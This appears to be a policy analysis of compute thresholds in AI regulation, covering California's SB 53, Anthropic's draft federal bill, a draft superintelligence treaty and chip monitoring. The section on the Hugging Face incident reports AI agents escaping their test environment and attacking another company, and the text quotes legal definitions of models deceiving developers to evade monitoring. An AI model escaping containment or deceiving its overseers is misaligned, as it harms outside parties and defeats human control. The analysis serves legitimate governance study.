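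Some outside evidence supports the point about GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Epoch also estimated that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, after years in which each GPT model had used far more than the last.

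Kaplan's figures concern loss, so they don't directly show how much compute any model used. They do make it more plausible that a company could improve its models for a year without much larger training runs. McCandlish gives the same explanation and attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects the effect to grow as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms.

If his figures are right under the law's method of counting compute, SB 53 didn't require a transparency report for most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic publishes long safety documents anyway, and the law accepts them in place of a separate report. But the Legislature passed SB 53 so that such disclosure would not depend on a company's goodwill. Another company could train a comparable model below the threshold and publish nothing.

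The best argument for a threshold of 10^25 is that one of the largest developers reports frontier models below 10^26. California excluded models below 10^26 on the understanding that they were behind the frontier or came from small companies. But the same evidence weakens the case for any compute threshold. If reinforcement learning and better algorithms can improve a model this much without a much larger training run, capable models will eventually fall below 10^25 too. Some of the Claude models may already be below it, since McCandlish said only that they were well below 10^26.

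### Anthropic's framework and the draft bill

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it described the 10^26 threshold as a starting point, according to McCandlish. In June 2026 the company published a proposal for federal law, the "Advanced AI Framework", which would set the threshold at 10^25 for large developers' models. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, a developer would count as large if it trains very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

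The spending test fills a gap in California's SB 53. A laboratory with rich investors and no products could train a dangerous model before it had any revenue. It would have only the lighter duties under SB 53, but all of them under Anthropic's framework once its research budget passed a billion dollars. However, the framework imposes no duties on a company that meets neither financial test, while SB 53 imposes a few duties on every developer above its compute threshold.

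In the autumn, Anthropic turned the framework into a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed that day that it was circulating the draft, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found certain kinds of imminent danger.

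Under the draft bill, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, but only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would bar every other federal department and agency from suspending a model. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

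These terms angered people who had expected something stronger from Anthropic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives, and argues that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had done.

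Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced on his blog, thezvi. Cimino said the company would change the draft bill's language on state law to make clearer that states keep an important role. He added that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for harm, which the draft had copied from California. Stanciuc (2026) also reported the coming revision in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

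The dispute shows that the effect of a compute threshold depends heavily on the duties attached to it. The October draft would have created new federal duties for models at both 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, but for the larger model it might also have removed some of the protection that California, New York and Illinois already provide. Someone who cares mainly about the larger model could reasonably prefer a stronger law with a threshold of 10^26 to this one at 10^25.

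McCandlish says a threshold of 10^25 would probably affect his company, Anthropic, more than most, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26. He admits that he can't see the rivals' data. If he is right, the 10^26 threshold currently favours Anthropic, and the company is asking to give up an advantage. That makes the choice of 10^25 look less self-serving than critics of the draft might suspect, though it doesn't explain why the draft's other terms were so mild.

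### Would a lower line have caught the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McCandlish cited the incident to argue for a lower threshold, saying that relying solely on 10^26 had left the incident outside regulation.

Compute could be part of the explanation. SB 53 requires incident reports only for frontier models, and OpenAI has not published training totals that would show whether the agents' models qualified. But the law also has a definition of a critical safety incident, and the attack would have had to fit one of its four descriptions:

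- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. Catastrophic here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

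Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Breaking into a company's computers is also unlikely to injure anyone directly. That leaves the fourth description. CalMatters omitted it when reporting that SB 53 covers only incidents with deaths, injuries or a realised catastrophe. The fourth description might have applied if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself, but a lawyer for the company could dispute almost every part of it.

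So the attack could have gone unreported even if the agents' models had used 10^27 operations, again because the September 2025 amendments limited several kinds of incident to those that result in actual harm. Newsom's response suggests he saw the problem the same way. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to prepare new recommendations. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), these include a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover loss of control "such as the Hugging Face attack".

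The state released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. According to CalMatters, it recommends requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents, and critical ones within 48 hours. The state would license independent auditors and could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers would also disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which a law based on a single training run would not reveal. The main recommendations CalMatters lists do not include a change to the compute threshold.

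*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's announcement of the report, calls for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. If legislators took that literally, small developers would have duties however little compute they used, which is a broader scope than lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would give. A bill would have to define who counts as an AI company, which the announcement doesn't settle.

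Anthropic's draft bill made both changes. Cimino says it requires a developer to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. With the threshold at 10^25, that rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack without any argument about deaths or deception. Mowshowitz objects that the draft still let the government halt a model only for dangers on the scale of a billion dollars or 50 lives. The developer would have had to report an attack like this one, but the government could have stopped the model only if the attack was evidence of a much larger danger.

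### The objection from start-ups

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, thinks a threshold of 10^25 operations is far too low. In remarks on 30 November, which EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that it would burden developers of much less capable systems. Leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times as many. Safety rules also have fixed costs, which a rich laboratory can absorb more easily than a small firm, so a law meant to restrain the largest companies could protect them from competition.

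Sacks had made a similar complaint in October, when the draft leaked. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He conceded that some of the proposals could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

Sacks's figure of 10^27 is hard to confirm. You's 2025 estimate was that a run of that size would need at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total. Developers have bought many more since then, so some of the largest models of late 2026 may well have reached 10^27. But McCandlish's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, suggests that other leading models used less than a tenth as much compute. A threshold based on the largest runs, at 10^27 or just below, would exclude those models. Sacks's comparison shows that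 10^25 is low relative to the biggest training runs, but not that models just above 10^25 are weak.

The concern about cost has a better basis. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $12.5 million, at the rental price and chip speed used earlier to estimate $125 million for 10^26. Many start-ups can raise $12.5 million. If the computing power that a dollar buys continues to double every two years, the same run will cost about $6 million in two years and $3 million in four. A law with a fixed line at 10^25 and no other condition would therefore cover more and more small companies, as Sacks predicts. The EU's presumption of systemic risk has this form, since it doesn't depend on revenue.

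Anthropic's proposal has a different form, combining a compute line with tests of AI revenue and research spending. A start-up that earns $20 million a year, spends $60 million on research and trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations would exceed the compute line but meet neither financial test, so the framework would not cover it. To be covered, it would have to multiply its AI revenue by 25 or its research budget by nearly 17. Yet even at its current size the start-up could hire a safety team, and it would be hard to call it a small firm caught by the law by accident.

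The reply holds only if the final bill keeps those financial tests. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the draft represents the framework's proposals, and Cimino called it a translation of them into legislative language, but Congress can change a bill considerably. If the AI industry keeps growing, $500 million in revenue will also eventually become less exceptional, and legislators would need to raise the figure from time to time for the same reason that they would need to revise the compute line.

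Sacks's objection would apply more directly if California simply replaced 10^26 with 10^25 in SB 53. The start-up in the example would then become a frontier developer, but its duties would be light: a short report with each new model, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The report consists mostly of facts that companies normally publish when they release a product. The expensive duties, such as the written plan and the risk assessments, would still begin at $500 million in revenue.

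A small company would still have to track its compute, get legal advice on whether it had crossed the line, and risk a penalty if it got this wrong. These costs are small next to a training bill of more than $10 million. They would be harder to justify if legislators later required audits or licensing at the same threshold, and a start-up could reasonably ask for a guarantee against that.

### What a tenfold change would reach

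With financial tests like Anthropic's, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would mainly add models rather than companies, because a developer that spends a billion dollars a year on AI research has probably already trained a model above 10^26. The law would also cover these developers' efficient models that perform as well as larger ones, and the smaller versions that they often sell to many more customers. The main companies it would add are rich developers that had deliberately kept all their training runs just below 10^26.

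Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, and Meta published its weights. Under a 10^26 rule, a company could do the same today without telling the state anything. A 10^25 rule would require it to assess the risks before release, when an assessment is most useful because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

DeepSeek-V3, trained with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would still fall below a threshold of 10^25, which suggests that the benefit of a lower line would be temporary. If the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months, as Pilz and colleagues reported for image recognition, a tenfold reduction offsets about two and a half years of progress, or less if progress is faster. Legislators who chose 10^25 in 2027 might face the same decision again before 2030, and in California they would have to pass a new law each time.

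Lowering the threshold tenfold would still leave out specialised models that need little compute. A biological model trained with as little compute as AlphaFold 2 would use at most a hundredth of the lower threshold, and a specialised military model could need just as little.

SB 53 also excludes such models for a reason that changing the threshold would not fix. A frontier model must be a foundation model, which the law defines as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that learns only from protein sequences to predict proteins meets none of these conditions, even if its training takes 10^27 operations. The revoked federal order avoided this problem by setting a separate threshold for biological data. California would have to rewrite its definition, or add a second one, before any threshold could apply to such models.

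## The case for treaty limits that reach small clusters

California and the EU use compute to decide which developers have to test, report or publish. Some researchers want an international treaty that would ban large training runs, and they would draw the line well below the EU's 10^25 operations. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which has argued for years that advanced AI could kill everyone. It would ban training above 10^24 operations, require approval above 10^22, and put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips under inspection.

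They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, by which they mean an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They acknowledged in 2025 that governments had no political will for such a treaty, and wrote the draft to have it ready if that changed.

### Why one violation would be too many

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired weapons. Scher and colleagues think a treaty on superintelligence would have to stop every country from building it, because a single system built outside the treaty would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

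*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why governments probably couldn't wait for someone to train a dangerous model and then take it away. Peter Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty, so the two papers aren't independent. Ordinary training leaves copies of a model's weights on many machines, and a developer who deleted every copy would have no way to prove it to a rival government. A handful of chips can run even a frontier model, so governments would have to watch every small cluster to contain a dangerous one, which is much harder than preventing the training run.

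Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they limit compute instead because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The limit therefore has to sit below the smallest training run that might be dangerous, with some room for error.

This reasoning is sound if a catastrophe is likely enough, and it depends mostly on that premise. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and that no other industry would be allowed to impose such a risk. Someone who thinks the chance is a thousand times smaller, or who expects a dangerous system to need far more than 10^25 operations, has much less reason to accept the treaty.

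The 10^24 figure is also open to challenge, because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025 and none had caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues reply that training methods keep improving, so a model trained with 10^24 operations when the treaty takes effect could be much more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. The low limit is a safety margin, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

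### What the draft would prohibit

| Training run | Compute | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Either kind, below its ban | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Either kind | Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |

The separate limit on further training, or post-training, covers models that people already have. A treaty couldn't recall their published weights, but it could try to stop anyone from greatly improving the models.

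A developer who wanted to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP but less than the relevant ban threshold would first have to give officials all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, at the training site. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and officials could demand copies of the model during training or order a pause.

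These thresholds are low by the standards of ordinary AI research. At the rental price and chip speed used earlier for a run of 10^26 operations, a run of 10^22 costs about $12,500 and one of 10^24 about $1.25 million. Llama 3.2 3B, at 1.6 × 10^23, would have needed approval from both governments, and DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, would have been illegal.

The treaty's technical body could exempt uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24. It could also change the thresholds quickly. Its director could lower one immediately in response to a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

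The post-training limit looks too high for its purpose. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning with 5,000 chip-hours of post-training, or about 6 × 10^21 operations if the chips ran as fast as they did in pre-training. The draft would not require even a report for that amount. A compute threshold low enough to cover such work would also cover a great deal of routine fine-tuning.

To close gaps like this one, the draft by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips and ways of making them. They concede that bans on research are normally a bad idea, but argue that compute limits can't stay effective for long if methods keep improving.

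The draft allows and encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, so even this treaty would leave out some of the small specialised models that concern other researchers. A protein model trained with 10^20 operations, like the early AlphaFold that Pilz and colleagues describe, would need no approval.

### How the proposed bans compare

Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an international agreement and found that four named thresholds. Two of the four are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), is a third, and it proposes that governments build the means to pause AI training worldwide. The table converts limits on computing speed into the equivalent number of H100s at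 their rated peak.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Clusters licensed or monitored above | Clusters banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s | No ban |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100 H100s | About 10,000 H100s |
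| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s |

The figure for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less firm than it looks in the table. Their paper introduces 10^25 as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite as a trigger for closer scrutiny, and closer scrutiny is weaker than a ban. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so he may have intended the stricter reading, a ban.

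The highest ban threshold in the table is a thousand times the lowest. Miotti and Aguirre would license models trained with between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, which requires an authority that can tell which of those models are safe. Scher and colleagues don't think anyone, including regulators, can do that yet. If they are right, 10^27 is much too high, because a licence would certify safety that nobody knows how to check. If safety tests become reliable, a ban at 10^24 will be hard to defend, because it would prohibit models that had a good chance of passing them.

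All three proposals with a hardware line set it below the size of a large data centre, but under Miotti's and Aguirre's, hardware at the line would take much longer to reach the ban. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100 H100s would need about 790 years to reach 10^27 operations, and 1,000 would need about 79. With a line at 16 H100s and a ban at 10^24 operations, it would take a few years.

### What sixteen chips can do

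At the earlier estimate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each H100, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10^15. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds:

6.4 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP per year

At that rate, the largest unmonitored cluster would need about five years to reach the ban at 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume that the chips run at half their peak speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as the more usual 16-bit numbers. They call this realistic but optimistic.

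| Limit | Time at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip | Time on the faster assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (ban on further training) | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban on new models) | 5 years | 2 years |

The cluster limit therefore protects the ban on new models fairly well, since few people would run the same computation for two to five years. It protects the post-training limit much less well, because someone with 16 chips and a published model could pass 10^23 operations within a few months, in a building that no inspector had a reason to visit.

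The margin also depends on how chips change. The draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents, so a chip ten times as powerful as an H100 would count as ten, and faster chips wouldn't raise the permitted capacity. But the hardware needed to reach the limit would get cheaper and smaller. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly because few individuals own that many. If chip prices keep falling at the rate assumed earlier, the same capacity will cost about $125,000 in 2029. The proposed restrictions on chip research are meant to slow this down.

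Methods matter more than chips. Scher and colleagues assume that methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, 16 chips that need five years to produce a result today could produce it two years from now in under seven months. The ban's threshold would still be 10^24 FLOP, but a model trained with that much compute might no longer be harmless.

Barnett says any training threshold depends on two conditions: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters to train, and models trained below the threshold must not be dangerous. The five-year calculation supports the first condition for now, at least for models trained from scratch. It does not address the second, which could fail even if every developer obeyed the treaty. Training spread over many small sites could also weaken a threshold.

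### Keeping track of the chips

To enforce the 16-chip rule, governments would have to know where nearly all AI chips are. The draft gives each country 120 days to find its covered clusters and submit a register of their locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers, which the country would then update every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give two weeks' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials oversaw its destruction.

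Owners could keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are and be open to inspectors. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a monitored building but could still use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy any.

Officials would then have to find out what the chips were doing, because running existing models would remain legal. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

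Under the draft, cloud companies would have to report more than they do now, including what ran on their chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also have them check who their customers are, as banks do to prevent money laundering. They also suggest building limits into the chips so that a cluster would shut down automatically if it went over a threshold, but acknowledge that such hardware isn't ready. Scher and colleagues think secure versions may be two to five years away, so their plan starts with inspectors on site.

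Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into controlling chips that officials already monitor, keeping new chips from going to unmonitored sites, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to stay feasible at a low threshold. Inspectors can check each known chip, and in the worst case governments can cut the power to a data centre or halt production at the few factories that make the chips.

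Hidden chips are harder to find in smaller clusters. A site with 10,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 may have the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. One automated classifier for satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

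Even so, much of what the treaty would ban is far too small for satellites to find. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in three days, and 1,000 would take a month. Inspectors would have to find most covered clusters through sales records, interviews, informants and owners' declarations. The sales records are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million AI chips may have no traceable owner, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

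Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, and say they chose 16 chips partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. But the draft gives inconsistent deadlines for the search. Its main text requires countries to find every covered cluster within 120 days, while an appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. A cluster near the top of that range could pass 10^24 operations in four to ten months, well before its registration was due.

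The inspection rules are also weak because the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the treaty's executive council agreed unanimously, and those two countries would at first be its only members. The draft tries to compensate by having both countries use their intelligence agencies and by offering whistleblowers asylum. If a country appeared to be building superintelligence anyway, others could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on its data centres.

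### The price of watching small clusters

The limit would reach well beyond AI companies, though Scher and colleagues are right that it would not affect hobbyists with a few gaming cards. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in the same building, so it could apply to a university department, a hospital or a small start-up. It could also apply to military and intelligence computers that have nothing to do with AI.

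The main harm to these users would be a loss of privacy. Unless exempted, a hospital that trained a model on patient records with more than 10^22 operations would have to let international officials examine the records. The draft sensibly requires supervised access and logs, and forbids inspectors from removing data. But the treaty would still violate Sastry and colleagues' first guardrail, on small-scale computing, and make their second, on private information, very difficult to follow.

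The treaty would also put people under surveillance. Officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside organisations that might do restricted research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Countries would have to make restricted research punishable. In the United States such a law might be unconstitutional, since the courts have never settled whether a similar secrecy rule for nuclear weapons violates the right to free speech.

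The restrictions on research might last for decades. Improvements in training and chip design that bring dangerous models closer also make harmless ones cheaper and reduce the electricity they use. Work on particular applications could continue, but the boundary would often be unclear. For example, a chemist who finds a more efficient way to train a drug-discovery model may have found one for general models too. The draft calls for a secure system for reporting such accidental discoveries.

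Scher and colleagues list several of these drawbacks themselves, along with losses to industry and the end of the American lead in AI. They accept that an authoritarian government could abuse the monitoring system, but argue that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. The comparison is fair if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon. If it wouldn't, people would live under surveillance that gave them little protection.

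Barnett recommends steps that would keep a treaty possible without committing anyone to it, and he expects them to cost relatively little. Governments could locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and limit direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from cloud companies instead. Under the sales limit, though, small laboratories would lose the option of running sensitive work on their own machines.

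### What evidence would settle it

The best evidence for such low limits would be a test showing that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could help someone kill large numbers of people, or could do much of the work of building a more dangerous successor. Governments could run such tests now, without a treaty, because many models of that size have published weights.

They could also track how the compute needed for a given ability changes over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest giving models a broad set of ability tests and lowering the threshold whenever a new model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best. The case for a low limit would become much stronger if the compute needed for a dangerous result kept falling towards 10^24, and would lose most of its force if that amount levelled off well above 10^25.

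The evidence Scher and colleagues had in 2025 didn't show danger at their proposed limit of 10^24 operations. They described models trained with about 10^22 operations as apparently innocuous, and chose 10^24 because they expected models below it to be safe with current methods. Their case depends on what they expect to happen next. Barnett argues that governments shouldn't wait for proof, since nobody knows where the point of no return is. He has a point about timing, because if a test found that a small published model was already dangerous, a ban on training would come too late for that model, and governments would have to control who could run it. But the same argument would justify almost any limit, however low, so it can't by itself show that 10^24 is the right one.

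It is easier to find out whether governments could enforce the limits. Scher and colleagues recommend pilot projects in verification. A useful pilot would place clusters of 16, 100 and 1,000 chips in ordinary buildings and test how many a foreign inspection team could find, first with access to sales records and then without. If the team missed most of the 100-chip clusters even with the host country's help, the 16-chip rule would be unenforceable against a host that wanted to hide small clusters.

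Other failures would be visible without an experiment. Governments might search for the million or so untraced chips and fail to account for most of them. The United States or China might refuse to let the other inspect its military data centres. Barnett thinks compute controls would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics card became enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

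The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. A compute treaty could likewise begin with the clusters inspectors can find, but countries could then no longer count on it to prevent every dangerous run.

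## The case for rules triggered by capability, developer or use

The proposals so far all set their thresholds in operations, at values from 10^22 to 10^27. Some critics think operations are the wrong thing to count and would rather apply a law according to what a model can do, who developed it, or what people use it for.

### Why critics distrust the operation count

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that existing thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the language-model company Cohere. Cohere's policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), draws heavily on her essay, so the two count as one line of criticism. The criticism is that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, which is in turn a poor guide to how much harm it will cause.

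Hooker notes that on a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent in two years. One model with 8 billion parameters, Aya 23, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model's parameter count alone does not determine its training compute. By the standard formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes as many operations as training a 176-billion-parameter model on about 680 billion. Some of the small models may therefore have used a lot of compute in training. But Hooker also lists improvements that add few or no training operations, such as cleaner data, access to tools and the ability to search documents. A user can give some models several books' worth of text along with a question. If the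 text contains sensitive biological data, the model may be able to help with something its training never covered.

On the second part, she compares two models trained with the same compute, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike. Cohere likens this to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, regardless of whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a dangling live wire. The same language model can do little damage when searching a historical archive but a lot when summarising hospital patients' notes.

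Hooker also doubts that anyone could choose the right threshold. Scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than its particular abilities, and many are based on fewer than a hundred models. Skill at writing code has improved fairly predictably with compute, but other abilities have been erratic. She found no justification for 10^25 or 10^26 in any of the policies that use them. Pistillo and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, arguing that if nobody can predict what large models will do, regulators should examine them. That is a good reason to examine the largest models, but not to assume that the others are safe.

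### How the United States came to rely on compute

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American policy settled on compute despite these problems because the government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent. Executive Order 14110 cited the danger of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and of cyberattacks as its justification, but its main threshold was set in computing operations. Officials could count chips and already knew how to license their export. Without a testable definition of "weaponization", they gradually came to treat compute, which was only a proxy, as the objective.

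Gupta and Reddie think US export controls on AI were easy to abandon because no rule specified which misuse they were meant to stop. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that controlled exports of advanced chips and some model weights. Four months later, under a new president, it announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie think the failure to specify the misuse turned the debate into a negotiation over business.

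The history fits their account but doesn't prove it. The order named the harms, though it gave no test for them, and a new administration can discard even a precise definition. With a better definition, officials would at least have had to say which danger they now considered acceptable.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047, reaches the milder conclusion that training compute "should not be used alone", partly because compute does not reflect how a developer distributes a model or how many people adopt it. If legislators use compute at all, the report recommends it as a first filter. It also recommends choosing a measure that fits the law's purpose. A law against misuse might use test results, for example, and one meant to spare start-ups might use revenue.

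The report also considers practical questions, such as how early anyone can know the figure and whether an outsider can check it. It cites an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which companies do nothing and nobody can tell whether the law required them to act.

### Testing what a model can do

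A capability trigger applies when a test shows that a model has some dangerous ability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares it to the American limit on lead in children's products, which depends on a laboratory test of the product itself.

Gupta and Reddie would start by defining when an AI system counts as weaponised. It would count if somebody intentionally used it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or if it could already cause such harm, whatever its developer intended. It would also count if it gave one side a decisive advantage in a conflict, or materially helped with any of these things. A crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining to find military targets would not count. Because the definition does not depend on compute, it can include a very small model. But words such as "decisive" and "materially" leave a lot of room for argument,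 probably more than a compute threshold does.

The tests would measure what a model can do rather than what it knows. A chemical test would check whether the model could design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make one, since describing a known nerve agent proves much less. A cyber test would measure how often the model produced a working attack on deliberately flawed software. Each test would also specify the hardware, so evaluators could tell whether a dangerous ability requires a data centre or only ordinary chips.

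Gupta and Reddie would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, design the tests, with the models hosted in a secure public facility. They would keep compute thresholds for export controls but revise them as test results came in. If a group of mid-range chips was found to be enough for a dangerous task, the Commerce Department would have to change its limits at once.

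Capability triggers suit large hosted models because the provider has the model, can let evaluators test it, and can add safeguards before customers use it. Capability triggers also help with derived models if evaluators test the original before its developer publishes the weights, and try fine-tuning it as a criminal might. After publication, a copy can gain abilities that nobody has tested. A small specialised model would also fail a capability test, but someone would have to run the test.

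Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise two objections to capability triggers. Dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. And if finding a danger brings new legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it. Both objections apply mainly to a law with no other trigger. A law can require certain developers to run tests whether or not they suspect a problem, but it then has to identify those developers in some other way.

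### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced models. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research into broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

Their main evidence is a pair of models that OpenAI released in September 2024, around the time of the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it performed much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many leading models at those tasks, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. A rule based on spending would cover OpenAI and could apply to both models without anyone calculating their compute.

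A spending test would also avoid some difficult questions about how to count compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a failed training run should count towards a model's total, and what should happen if a model above the line discovers a way to train its successor with less compute. Different states could answer differently, so the same model might be covered in one and exempt in another. A spending test has accounting problems too, because a company could describe research as product development, but regulators at least have long experience with company accounts.

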